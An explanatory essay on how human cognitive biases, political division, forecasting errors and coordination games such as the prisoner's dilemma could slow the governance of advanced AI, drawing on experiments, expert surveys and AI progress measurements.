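# How human bias, division and short time horizons could impede the governance of advanced AI

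## What it means to call civilisation fragile

Writers on global risk who call modern civilisation fragile mean that it is liable to suffer severe, lasting harm because it fails to respond to a danger in time. This is a narrower claim than that a war, a plague or a new technology could wreck it. A disaster that scientists had predicted and engineers knew how to prevent would reveal much more about how well humanity governs itself than an asteroid that nobody had the means to deflect.

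Much of the recent argument concerns advanced artificial intelligence. AI governance consists of the laws, standards, treaties and company rules meant to limit AI's harms. The worry is that people will misjudge the technology, disagree about it, put off controlling it and fail to act together until it is too late. This claim is conditional, so someone who doubts that AI is very dangerous can still accept that, if it were, societies might not use the means they have to control it.

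Calling a danger "known" requires care, because most disasters look foreseeable afterwards. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, a 2008 book chapter by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes an experiment based on a real lawsuit about flooding from a blocked drawbridge. Of the people given only the information the city had at the time, 76% judged a flood so unlikely that no precautions were necessary. Of those also told that the flood had happened, 57% judged it so likely that the city had been negligent. Telling a third group to guard against hindsight made no difference (56%). So a past disaster counts as evidence of fragility only if the warning stood out beforehand. Yudkowsky makes the same point about the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 after a rubber seal lost its flexibility in the cold. To prevent the explosion, he argues,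 engineers would have had to act on every warning that looked as serious as the one about the seal.

### The steps of a response

A response to a shared danger needs at least six things to go right.

1. Somebody notices the danger.
2. Enough people with influence agree that it is real.
3. They give weight to harm that lies years away, against costs that fall now.
4. People, companies or states contribute, whether in money, forgone profit or delay.
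5. The parties whose cooperation matters reach an agreement on who does what.
6. Somebody enforces the agreement, early enough to matter.

Failure at any one of these can leave a danger as great as before. This happens when nobody enforces a well-drafted treaty, or when everyone acknowledges a danger but nobody pays to reduce it.

Suppose that each step succeeds nine times in ten, and that success at one has no bearing on success at another. The chance that all six succeed is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 53%. A society that is pretty good at everything still fails almost half the time. To bring the whole chain up to 90%, each step would have to succeed about 98% of the time. Intuition is a poor guide to sums like this: citing work by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, Yudkowsky notes that people overestimate the chance that seven events of 90% probability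 will all occur. (If the events are independent, the answer is 48%.)

The 53% figure is only an illustration, because the 90% success rates are invented and the steps can't safely be assumed to be independent. If all one knows is that each of six steps succeeds 90% of the time, the chance that all six succeed could be anywhere from 40%, if no two steps ever fail together, to 90%, if they all fail on the same occasions.

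In practice, the steps share causes. A company that stands to lose from regulation can fund doubt about the danger and then lobby against the agreement. A trusted scientific body can help people notice a danger and later help them check that everyone is complying. Shared causes tend to push the chance that every step succeeds above 53%. They also make failures cluster, so fixing one step does little if the same cause has made three others fail. Time pressure can lower the chance of success, since a society that spends a decade agreeing that a danger is real has a decade less to negotiate. A calculation that doesn't assume independence multiplies the chance of each step given how the earlier ones went, and those chances are much harder to guess.

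The simple chain also leaves out second attempts. Two independent tries at 53% give a 78% chance that at least one works. How many tries a society gets depends on how fast the danger grows, and AI is advancing quickly. METR, a research organisation, measures the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system can complete with a 50% success rate. *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put this at about three and a half hours for OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, though a later correction lowered recent values by up to a fifth. By May 2026, METR's tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, showed at least 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, but METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

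### How the claim developed

The 2008 chapter starts from individual judgement. Yudkowsky reasons that almost nobody wants to destroy the world, since even reckless scientists and bad governments need a world in which to pursue their aims. He concludes that "if the Earth is destroyed, it will probably be by mistake", and uses research on cognitive bias to identify likely mistakes. A cognitive bias is a systematic error in judging facts or drawing inferences, as opposed to random errors that cancel out across many people. One example is scope neglect, the tendency to value preventing a harm almost without regard to how many it affects. Yudkowsky argues that high stakes do not remove such biases. People in bias experiments do not err on purpose, so offering them money (in one case the equivalent of three months' salary) does not generally eliminate the error.

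His last example is about groups. The psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke seep into a room where people were waiting. Of those who sat alone, 75% reported it. When three unsuspecting people sat together, somebody reported the smoke only 38% of the time, and a person seated with two confederates who ignored it reported it only 10% of the time. Each person may have left the job to the others, or may have looked round for signs of alarm, seen calm faces and decided that nothing was wrong. Selfishness cannot explain the result, because the smoke threatened the people who stayed put. People who would have acted sensibly alone failed to act together, and the claim about civilisation is that the same thing happens on a larger scale.

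Yudkowsky warns that learning about biases gives people a new way to dismiss opponents, and so may make them slower to change their own minds. He advises showing where someone is wrong on the facts before explaining the error psychologically. Proof that a government is biased would not show that AI is dangerous.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, shifted attention from minds to institutions in "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Humanity has so far drawn white balls, which are beneficial, and grey ones, which are mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom's hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless civilisation leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic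 default condition". That condition has three features:

- States have a limited capacity for preventive policing, and cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone opposes.
- The world has a limited capacity for global governance, and no reliable way to solve coordination problems between states.
- People's motives vary widely, and at least a few would use a destructive technology if they had it.

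He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in global output of more than 50% that lasts over a decade.

None of the three features is an error of judgement. Bostrom asks readers to imagine that physics had allowed anyone to build a nuclear weapon from household materials. People with perfect judgement would have understood the danger at once, but cities would still have been destroyed. A reader persuaded by Yudkowsky would try to improve reasoning, whereas one persuaded by Bostrom would look to policing and international institutions. Bostrom did not claim to have shown that the hypothesis is true, and it is hard to see what would show it. The fact that no one has yet drawn a black ball is equally consistent with the urn containing none and with luck.

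During the 2010s psychologists repeated many well-known experiments and often failed to get the original results, so the psychological half of the argument can no longer rest on Yudkowsky's 2008 list of biases alone. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (2025), by Davies and Roy-Stang, cognitive scientists at Carleton University, extends that list and applies it to the public, developers and policymakers. It drops biases where the evidence looked weak or where they could find no clear example from AI. It also distinguishes cognitive biases from political ones, which are influences built into social systems, and attributes bad decisions to the two together.

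Davies and Roy-Stang report in their review that researchers have named more than 200 biases, some under several names, and have no agreed way to classify them. The biases can also lead people to overrate or underrate the danger of AI, depending on whether they keep reading headlines about extinction or assurances from companies. Davies and Roy-Stang mostly reason by analogy from experiments on other subjects, and they propose new experiments to test whether the biases apply to AI as predicted. Until someone runs those experiments, the link between biases seen in the laboratory and failed AI policy remains a plausible conjecture.

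### Two games

Bostrom's point about coordination rests on ideas from economics and game theory, including that of a public good, which everyone enjoys whether or not they helped to pay for it. A lower risk of an AI disaster is a public good. If a safety measure costs one company 10 and gives ten companies, including that one, a benefit of 3 each, the total benefit is 30. But the company that pays loses 7, so it has a reason to wait for another company to do it.

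With two parties, the same conflict is a prisoner's dilemma. Each party does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose two AI developers, A and B, each choose between testing a new system fully and rushing it out. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B tests fully | B rushes |
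|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A rushes** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B tests, A gets 4 by rushing and 3 by testing. If B rushes, A gets 2 by rushing and 1 by testing. A therefore rushes in both cases. B reasons the same way, so they get 2 each when they could have had 3 each by both testing.

In an assurance game, each party prefers to cooperate if and only if it expects the others to cooperate. Two payoffs change, so that each developer now gets 4 if both are careful, perhaps because an accident would ruin them both, and only 3 if it rushes while the other is careful.

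| Assurance game | B tests fully | B rushes |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests fully** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **A rushes** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

A's best choice now depends on how likely it thinks B is to test. With these numbers, A should test if it thinks that chance is better than even. Promises that each side can verify may be enough to get both developers to test. They are not enough in the prisoner's dilemma, because a developer that was certain its rival would test would still rush. Getting both to test in that case requires changing the payoffs, and any penalty above 1 for rushing would be sufficient. Much of the disagreement about AI governance is about which table is closer to the truth.

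### What 272 experts thought

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study of 24 AI risks, including governance failure, with 272 specialists from 37 countries. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. For each risk within their expertise, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm in the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage on a similar scale to something such as democracy or privacy.

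The study defines governance failure as regulation and oversight that "fail to keep pace with AI development" and so cannot manage the risks. Saeri and colleagues report that, if governments and companies carry on as they are, the chance of catastrophe is about 14% for governance failure and 16.6% for competitive dynamics, their term for AI races between companies or states. Individual answers varied a lot. One panellist gave governance failure 40%, reasoning that it causes other harms, particularly racing and unsafe deployment.

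The experts also rated a second scenario, in which governments and companies make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. The figure for competitive dynamics then fell by about ten points, to 7%. This drop is a rough measure of fragility, since it represents the risk of catastrophe that the panel thinks cost-effective measures would remove. However, the scenario description was deliberately brief, so experts may have pictured quite different policies, and the survey did not ask which measures would work or how likely anyone was to adopt them.

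The panel disagreed about whether AI developers face a prisoner's dilemma. One member expected market forces to push companies into releasing systems they privately believed harmful, as had happened in the car and chemical industries. Another thought developers share an interest in avoiding an AI version of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and need only "a little bit of coordination", for instance through a jointly owned insurance company. This member was less sure that such coordination would work between states.

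It is reasonable to treat the percentages as a record of what worried specialists believe. The panellists study AI risk for a living, some of them volunteered, and about 79% came from Europe or North America. Specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher odds than proven forecasters do. Saeri and colleagues mention forecasting tournaments whose estimates for 2030 ran from 0.01% to 0.35%, though for a far worse catastrophe (800 million deaths in one of them). The percentages for the 24 risks also can't be added together, because the risks aren't independent. The researchers point out in MIT Sloan's press release for the study, *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026), that the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact.

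The experts assigned most of the responsibility for reducing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged users and the general public to be the most exposed. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers, concludes in the MIT Sloan release that laws and treaties may become necessary because competition gives laboratories and governments little reason to slow down.

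Others argue that division protects, because when many bodies decide separately, one can make a terrible mistake without committing the rest to it. Bostrom conceded that the surveillance and global authority needed to leave the semi-anarchic condition could also serve a tyranny. Saeri and colleagues allow that shared responsibility may work as defence in depth, with each body catching some of what the others miss. Three safeguards that each miss one danger in ten would together miss only one in a thousand if they failed independently. The study gives a reason to doubt that AI safeguards would do so. Competition puts careful developers at a disadvantage and gives developers a reason to press governments for weaker rules, so developers and governments, the two groups the panel relied on most, could weaken together.

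## Why people misjudge fast growth and unprecedented risks

People tend to notice a danger late when it grows by a constant factor, which delays their response. *Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018), a doctoral dissertation in business, gives the example of a disease that starts with one person and doubles every day. After 27 days it has reached less than 1% of humanity, and a week later everyone has it. A government that waited until 1% of people were ill would have about seven days left to act.

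People usually underestimate quantities that grow by a constant factor, because they treat them as if they grew by a constant amount. Psychologists call this error exponential growth bias. Researchers can measure it more cleanly than most biases relevant to AI, because the questions that test for it have right answers.

### Exponential growth bias

In 1975, the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria published the first experiment on people's tendency to underestimate exponential growth. They showed participants tables and graphs of pollution figures that grew this way and asked them to extend the series. Ninety percent of participants gave less than half the correct answer, and two-thirds gave less than a tenth of it (cited in Teichman and Zamir, 2022).

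Those percentages may be unreliable. In *On getting it right by being wrong*, Hamann (2022) argues that a classic, increasingly cited experiment from some 45 years before COVID-19 is seriously flawed. The date suggests this is the 1975 study. Hamann also sees the case as a reminder that experienced researchers underestimate exponential growth too. Later researchers found the bias by other methods, so the evidence for it doesn't depend on the 1975 numbers.

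One of the better tests comes from two economists. Levy and Tasoff, in *Exponential-Growth Bias and Lifecycle Consumption* (2016), asked a representative sample of Americans to compare the values of financial assets, and paid them for accuracy. To describe the errors they used a formula with a single parameter, α, for how accurately a person perceives compounding. If a quantity grows by a fraction *i* in each of *n* periods, the correct multiple is (1 + *i*)ⁿ. The perceived multiple is:

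perceived growth = (1 + α*i*)ⁿ + *n*(1 − α)*i*

When α is 1, the second term vanishes and the person estimates growth correctly. When α is 0, the first term is 1 and the person adds the same amount in every period. For values in between, the person calculates as if only some of the interest earned further interest.

Suppose an AI system can complete tasks that take a person one hour, and this length doubles every four months. Growth in each four-month period is 100%, so *i* is 1, and there are six periods in 24 months.

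| Months from now | Correct (α = 1) | Partly biased (α = 0.6) | Linear reader (α = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 hours | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| 8 | 4 hours | 3.4 hours | 3 hours |
| 12 | 8 hours | 5.3 hours | 4 hours |
| 24 | 64 hours | 19 hours | 7 hours |

The middle column shows the typical case, because 0.6 was the median α in Levy and Tasoff's sample. About a third of participants had an α of 0, and 96% had one below 1, even though they answered online and could have used a calculator or asked a friend. Three-quarters got growth over a single period exactly right, as the formula predicts, so the bias appears only when growth compounds. Accuracy was unrelated to age or education, and showing people a graph didn't help. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* (2022), a plan for a systematic review, cites evidence of the bias even among people with advanced training in mathematics.

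The way growth is presented affects how much people underestimate it. Levy and Tasoff point out that people who overlook compounding miss more of it when growth is stated over shorter periods. Doubling every four months is the same as growing eightfold every year, but a reader who extrapolates linearly from the yearly figure expects 15 hours after two years, compared with the 7 hours in the table for one who uses the four-month figure. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, gave one group growth rates and another doubling times, and found a much smaller bias with doubling times. METR and others describe AI progress in doubling times, so their readers may judge it better than participants judge growth in experiments that use annual percentages.

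People also underestimate the benefit of slowing growth. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, participants who saw daily growth rates drastically underestimated how many infections a lower rate would prevent. In the AI example, if the doubling time went from four months to eight, the task length after two years would be 8 hours instead of 64. Someone who assumes linear growth would expect 4 hours instead of 7, and may doubt that the slowdown is worthwhile.

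All of this concerns what follows from a given growth rate. It doesn't show whether the growth will continue. If growth in the example above stopped after a year, the true figure at 24 months would be 8 hours, and the linear reader's estimate of 7 would be closer than the expert's 64.

### Experiments on AI

In a later paper, *Unaware and Unaccepting* (2024), Meikle and Bryan Bonner of the University of Utah conclude that people underestimate AI because of exponential growth bias, and that they reject unwelcome implications of fast progress even when they predicted the growth rate themselves. A University of Kansas press release, *People underestimate AI capabilities due to 'exponential growth bias,' study finds*, describes two experiments with several hundred Americans. For one question, participants imagined that AI would equal human intelligence in 20 years and rated how positive they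 felt about that future.

In the same release, Meikle illustrates the bias by asking whether people would prefer a billion dollars or a penny doubled 64 times, and says the doubled penny would be worth "more than 184 billion dollars". The correct figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times more, and the mistake is an easy one that itself illustrates the bias. Teichman and Zamir give the number of grains in the old chessboard story, where one grain doubles from square to square, as 18,446,744,073,709,551,615, which is one less than the number of pennies.

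Meikle's dissertation contains earlier experiments on the same two ideas, with online participants who earned between 10 and 30 cents each. In one, Meikle split 802 people into two groups. One group estimated how intelligent computers are compared with humans and how much more intelligent computers become each year. Meikle then showed them what their answers implied for computers 50 years later. For example, a participant who thought humans were 1,000 times more intelligent than computers and chose 50% annual growth learned that computers would become about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. The other group did the same with chimpanzees in place of humans.

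On a scale from 1 to 7, people agreed less with the implications of their answers when computers overtook humans (4.29) than when computers overtook chimpanzees (4.54). Among the 318 people who had chosen growth of 50% or more, the gap was wider (4.31 against 4.89), a real but modest difference of a little over a third of a standard deviation. The averages are all above the midpoint of the scale. Most of these people leaned slightly towards accepting the conclusion, though less so when it was unflattering to humans, so "reject" is too strong a word for their response.

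Balking at a conclusion like this can be rational. Someone who learns that their growth rate implies something absurd may sensibly decide that the rate was wrong, and it is hard to know what "600,000 times more intelligent" would mean. The chimpanzee group is a partial answer to this objection, because its numbers were just as strange. Meikle's explanation is motivated reasoning, which means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants.

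Two further experiments partly support him. In the first, with 639 participants, average agreement with forecasts about AI was 4.16 when the wording was neutral. It fell to 3.66 when the wording mentioned harms such as mass unemployment, but barely changed, at 4.15, when it mentioned benefits. In the second, with 909 participants, Meikle tested whether fast growth makes people resist forecasts of bad outcomes even more strongly. He found no significant effect, though he suspects that the sample was too small.

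The dissertation also has evidence that people underestimate growth and have outdated beliefs about AI. Meikle asked 455 people to guess, without calculating, what a dollar would become if it grew at rates from 10% to 500% a year. At 100% a year for 20 years, the answer is about $1.05 million, and the median error was $1.03 million. In September 2017, he asked 213 others when computers would be able to do various tasks. The median answer was 2020 both for beating a human at matching images and for beating a professional at poker, although computers had done so in 2015 and 2017. These mistakes may come from not having read the news rather than from misjudging compound growth, though ignorance of what AI can do is also a problem for governance.

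### What correcting the bias did during COVID-19

In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) tested whether people who understand exponential growth better are more willing to support social distancing. They ran three online experiments with Americans in the second half of March 2020. In the first, participants estimated the number of US cases on each of the previous five days. Their estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did. Participants had pictured the growth as flatter than it was, rather than dismissing the virus.

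In the second experiment, some participants first read three sentences explaining that many people forget the virus spreads faster each day and that US cases were doubling every three days. They guessed more accurately and supported social distancing more than the others did. This alone doesn't prove that better arithmetic increased support, because the message also contained alarming news. The third experiment addressed this by showing all participants the current number of cases and the three-day doubling time, and asking them to estimate the number 15 days ahead. Half also made four intermediate guesses, one for every three days. Their final estimates were 173% higher than the other half's, and they were more willing to support distancing and a lockdown.

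The evidence on support is weaker than the evidence on estimates. The P values for support were 0.019 and 0.024, so chance alone would produce differences at least as large as those observed about one time in 50 and one time in 40, respectively. A P value doesn't measure how much people's views changed, and people who support a lockdown in a survey may not obey one. Still, in a German study, *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, a short educational message also reduced the bias and raised consent to distancing.

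Knowing about the bias apparently doesn't prevent it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, at least 83% of participants asked to estimate case numbers believed that other people would guess too low, but then guessed too low themselves. Working through the steps may be what helps, and Lammers and colleagues add that people in March 2020 had a strong personal reason to pay attention. A graph did not help Levy and Tasoff's participants, who were thinking about hypothetical savings.

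AI's growth is harder to judge than the virus's. Everyone agreed on what counted as an infection, and more infections were clearly worse. A longer task horizon could lead to better medical research or a more dangerous cyberattack, so someone who recognizes how fast AI is growing may still welcome it.

### Scope neglect and availability

Even people who get the numbers right may not care in proportion to them. In a study from the early 1990s, the economist William Desvousges and colleagues asked separate groups what they would pay for nets to stop migrating birds from drowning in oil ponds. The average answer was $80 to save 2,000 birds a year, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000, so people offered only a tenth more to save a hundred times as many birds.

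Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter discusses two explanations for this study's result. People may picture a single exhausted bird with its feathers soaked in oil, and decide how much to pay based on how that image makes them feel. Or they may be paying for the satisfaction of having helped, which a small donation to a small cause can provide. Under either explanation, the number of victims has little effect on how much people will pay.

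The bird study has well-known problems. Exxon paid for it after the Exxon Valdez oil spill, when the company had an interest in discrediting surveys that put a price on environmental damage. The questionnaire also described the largest number, 200,000 birds, as about 2% of the population, so participants could reasonably have thought all three numbers were small. Richard Carson, an economist who defends such surveys, found in a 1997 review that most studies detected some sensitivity to scale.

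People can respond to the scale of a risk and still respond far too little. Yudkowsky cites work by Carson himself with Robert Mitchell, in which the stated risk of death from chlorinated drinking water increased 600-fold but people's willingness to pay to remove it only quadrupled. If attitudes to AI follow the same pattern, a policy that prevents a billion deaths would attract only somewhat more support than one that prevents a million. However, this extrapolates from studies about ponds and tap water, and people may feel differently about catastrophic risks.

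A danger with no precedent is also hard to judge because nobody can remember it happening. Tversky and Kahneman proposed in 1973 that people judge how common something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they named the availability heuristic. It works well when the examples people remember are representative. In a 1978 study by the psychologist Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues, participants thought that accidents, which get more news coverage than disease, killed about as many people as disease did, when disease killed about 16 times as many.

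People on flood plains often refuse flood insurance even when governments subsidise it heavily, and Yudkowsky cites research suggesting that they struggle to imagine a flood worse than the ones they have lived through. The economist Justin Gallagher, in *Learning about an Infrequent Event* (2014), tracked policies across the United States and found that purchases jumped in the year after a flood, then gradually returned to their earlier level. Purchases also rose, by about a third as much, in communities that had stayed dry but shared a television market with the flooded ones.

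The jump in insurance coverage after a flood could be sensible, since people can learn something about the river from it. The later decline is harder to defend, because the river is usually no safer several years on. Forgetting isn't the only reason people go without insurance, since some can't afford it and others count on disaster relief. But availability fits the timing and the effect of television better than either of those explanations.

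The prediction for AI is that people will take seriously the harms they have seen, such as faked images or lost jobs, and give little thought to a loss of control, which has never occurred at scale. But almost everyone can recall a film about murderous machines, so an unprecedented catastrophe may still be easy to imagine, though not in a form that resembles what researchers worry about.

### Optimism and the illusion of control

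Optimism bias is the tendency to expect better outcomes than the evidence supports. In 1980 the psychologist Neil Weinstein asked students how likely they were to experience various good and bad events compared with their classmates. On average, they thought the good events were more likely to happen to them and the bad ones less likely, which can't be true of everybody. People seem to compare themselves with someone unusually careless or unlucky, and to overlook that others take the same precautions they do.

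Many researchers have repeated Weinstein's result, but they disagree about what it means. Adam Harris and Ulrike Hahn argued in 2011 that unbiased people could produce much of the effect. Suppose a disease will strike one person in 20. The average risk is 5%, but 19 out of 20 people will escape the disease. If those people have any reliable information about their own health, most of them should rate their risk below average.

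Meikle cites a 2018 Gallup survey in which most Americans thought that AI would eliminate jobs, but not their own. This looks like a textbook case of optimism, but the same objection applies. AI could eliminate many jobs while most workers kept theirs, and then most of them would be right. Comparisons between people are also useless for the largest risks, because nobody can expect to be luckier than their neighbours in a disaster that kills everyone. Weinstein's method doesn't measure optimism about the world as a whole, which is what matters for those risks.

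The illusion of control is the belief that one can influence outcomes that one can't. In 1975 the psychologist Ellen Langer sold lottery tickets to office workers and then offered to buy them back. Those who had chosen their ticket wanted $8.67 on average, compared with $1.96 for those who had been handed one. Langer argued that people feel in control of chance events that share features with tasks of skill, such as choice and practice. Anton Kühberger and colleagues had trouble reproducing the ticket result in the 1990s. In 2011 Francesca Gino and colleagues found that people overestimated their control when they had little and underestimated it when they had a lot.

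*Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk*, a forum post that excerpts a research agenda on existential risk, lists the illusion of control and scope neglect among biases that could make an AI disaster more likely. A developer who has trained a system, corrected its mistakes and switched it off many times might be prone to the illusion because they are used to being in charge. Whether that experience misleads them depends on how much control they really have, and Gino and colleagues' result gives no reason to assume that people always overestimate their control.

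### The record of AI forecasts

Forecasters have sometimes greatly underestimated AI progress, as the biases found in laboratory studies would suggest. In 2021 the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt commissioned professional forecasters to predict the best AI scores in June 2022. He reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that they expected 12.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems, and the actual score was 50.3%. On a broad multiple-choice exam, they expected 57.1% and the actual score was 67.5%. But progress was slower than they had forecast on a test of whether image recognition survives deliberate tampering.

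In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute asked participants in a forecasting tournament how likely it was that an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Specialists gave this a probability of 8.6%. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record on earlier questions, gave it 2.3%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the standard in July 2025.

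*Empiricists vs Extrapolators*, an opinion essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, attributes the repeated underestimates to "exponential blindness", but that explanation only partly fits. A test score can't grow exponentially for long because it stops at 100%, and the mathematics score rose largely because of one new model. The forecasters failed to foresee that jump, which is a different mistake from failing to compound a known rate. Caution could also explain the errors.

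Other forecasts have predicted too much progress. Meikle asked Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, when self-driving cars would cover 90% of the miles driven in the United States. Russell called himself more pessimistic than most experts and said it probably wouldn't happen until 2025 or 2030. The median answer from 100 members of the public was 2055. In 2026 humans still drive nearly all the miles, so the public's answer looks more accurate than the experts' so far, although Meikle presented the contrast as a sign that laypeople underestimate technology. Forecasters who expect fast progress sometimes move their predictions later, too. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, known for its scenario *AI 2027*, published a revised model that put the full automation of coding several years later than its previous model had.

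The public often expects human-level AI sooner than experts do. Meikle asked 388 laypeople questions from two expert surveys. Their median date for a 50% chance of AI that can do most human jobs was 2040, compared with 2045 for the experts. For a computer that passes a one-hour Turing test, in which a questioner tries to tell it from a person, the laypeople's date was 2030 and the experts' was 2040. Meikle had predicted that laypeople would give later dates than experts. In GovAI's *High-level machine intelligence* (2019), Americans gave a 54% chance that machines would do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human within ten years. The polling company Public First also found that people expected human-level AI in the 2030s, earlier than the expert consensus.

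These answers are hard to reconcile with the idea that ordinary people systematically expect AI to arrive later than it will. They are compatible with the narrower claim that people don't work out what will happen before the date they name, or what follows from it. For example, someone can tell a pollster that human-level AI will arrive in 2035 and still plan a career that assumes it won't.

The wording of a question can shift experts' forecasts by decades. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, asking some when machines would outperform humans at every task and others when machines could take over every occupation. The median dates for a 50% chance were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations, even though occupations are made up of tasks. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the median answer to the same question in 2022. Estimates this unstable can't show whether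 the average expert is biased in one direction.

The same difficulty is behind a dispute about the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP. One of its questions described slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 and asked what share of the panel would pick each as the closest match when 2030 came. The average answer for rapid progress was 23%. Critics objected to treating this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. A panellist who is sure that 23% of the panel will pick rapid progress gives the same answer as one who sees a 23% chance that everyone will pick it and a 77% chance that no one will. Critics also complained that the "slow" scenario already included quite capable AI, so no scenario matched the view of somebody who expected less.

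In the panel's June 2026 results, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert put artificial general intelligence at 2050, if it arrives this century at all. To qualify, AI had to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. That definition is so demanding that an expert could give a late date and still expect very disruptive systems much earlier. The institute has concluded from recent benchmark results that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

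### Whether the same biases can exaggerate AI risk

Most of these biases can also lead people to see too much danger. Levy and Tasoff's formula for exponential growth bias, for example, implies that people expect shrinking quantities to shrink faster than they do. Suppose an AI system's error rate halves every year. Someone extrapolating linearly would subtract half the original errors each year and expect a flawless system after two years. In fact, a quarter of the errors would remain. The same bias could therefore lead someone to underestimate the length of tasks AI can attempt and overestimate how reliably it will finish them.

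Availability bias can also lead people to overestimate AI. *The 99th Percentile Illusion in AI*, a forum post that offers an argument rather than data, suggests that people judge AI by its most impressive outputs because those are the ones that circulate. A viral demonstration comes to mind more easily than dull failures that no one posted. People would then overestimate how autonomous and dependable today's systems are, and perhaps how dangerous they are.

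Scope neglect can lead people to exaggerate a risk if a harm to a few people alarms them nearly as much as a harm to millions. People also tend to focus on how terrible an outcome would be and ignore how unlikely it is, a habit the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls probability neglect. Talk of human extinction seems likely to produce that reaction.

*Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk* treats overestimating risk as a separate problem, which would deprive humanity of a technology's benefits. The paper argues that this wasn't holding AI back, since researchers were well funded and generally optimistic. That is a fair reason for people worried about AI disasters to concentrate on underestimation, but it is weaker evidence about the public or legislators, who have different incentives and see different news.

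Experimenters can measure exponential growth bias by comparing participants' answers with the correct one, but nobody knows the correct probability of an AI catastrophe. To show that someone's estimate is too low or too high, a critic needs independent evidence about the AI systems, including what they can do, how they fail and whether their operators can stop them.

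## How groups come to disagree about AI risk

People rely on one another to judge how likely an AI catastrophe is. They copy colleagues, trust some experts more than others and notice what their political allies think. This is mostly sensible, because no one has time to check everything. But sensible people who do this can still become bitterly divided or all make the same mistake.

### Reasoning that protects a group

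Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argues that people tend to adopt whatever view of a risk prevails in the group they identify with. One person's opinion about climate change has no noticeable effect on the climate, but voicing an opinion the group rejects can lose that person friends or customers. Each individual may therefore gain by believing what the group believes, even if everyone would be better off with the truth. Kahan calls this identity-protective cognition, a kind of motivated reasoning in which people favor the conclusion that keeps them in good standing with their group.

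He tested the idea with Ellen Peters and other colleagues in "Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government" (2017). They showed some of their 1,111 American participants made-up results from a skin cream trial.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| **Used the cream** | 223 | 75 |
| **Did not use it** | 107 | 21 |

Of the people who used the cream, 75% got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't. The cream seems to work at first glance because the largest number in the table, 223, is the number of users who got better. Most participants got this wrong, though people who were good with numbers did better. Other participants saw the same figures in a table about cities that had or had not banned carrying concealed handguns, with columns showing whether crime fell or rose. The researchers swapped the column headings for some participants, so the right answer was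 sometimes that the ban had worked and sometimes that it had backfired.

Liberals and conservatives were both more likely to find the right answer to a question about guns when that answer suited their politics than when it didn't. The gap was about 25 percentage points among the less numerate participants and about 45 among the more numerate. Kahan's explanation is that numerate people do the harder calculation mainly when they dislike their first impression. If so, better education could deepen political disputes.

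Later studies cast doubt on the claim that numerical skill strengthens politically motivated reasoning. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand (2023) found no association between the two in a large probability sample of Americans. A preregistered replication by Emil Persson and colleagues (2021) also found little support for the claim, although an Australian study of climate data by Matthew Nurse and Will Grant (2020) reported the effect. The evidence for the basic bias is stronger. Peter Ditto and colleagues (2019) combined 51 experiments and found that liberals and conservatives both rated the same information more favourably when it supported their side, to about the same degree.

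Even that bias need not come from group loyalty. Someone who has read ten studies showing that gun bans work has a decent reason to check more carefully an eleventh that contradicts them. Tappin and others have pointed out that experiments like Kahan's rarely separate political loyalty from prior beliefs, because the two usually go together. The distinction affects what might help, since enough new evidence should eventually persuade someone reasoning from prior beliefs but may not persuade someone protecting a social position.

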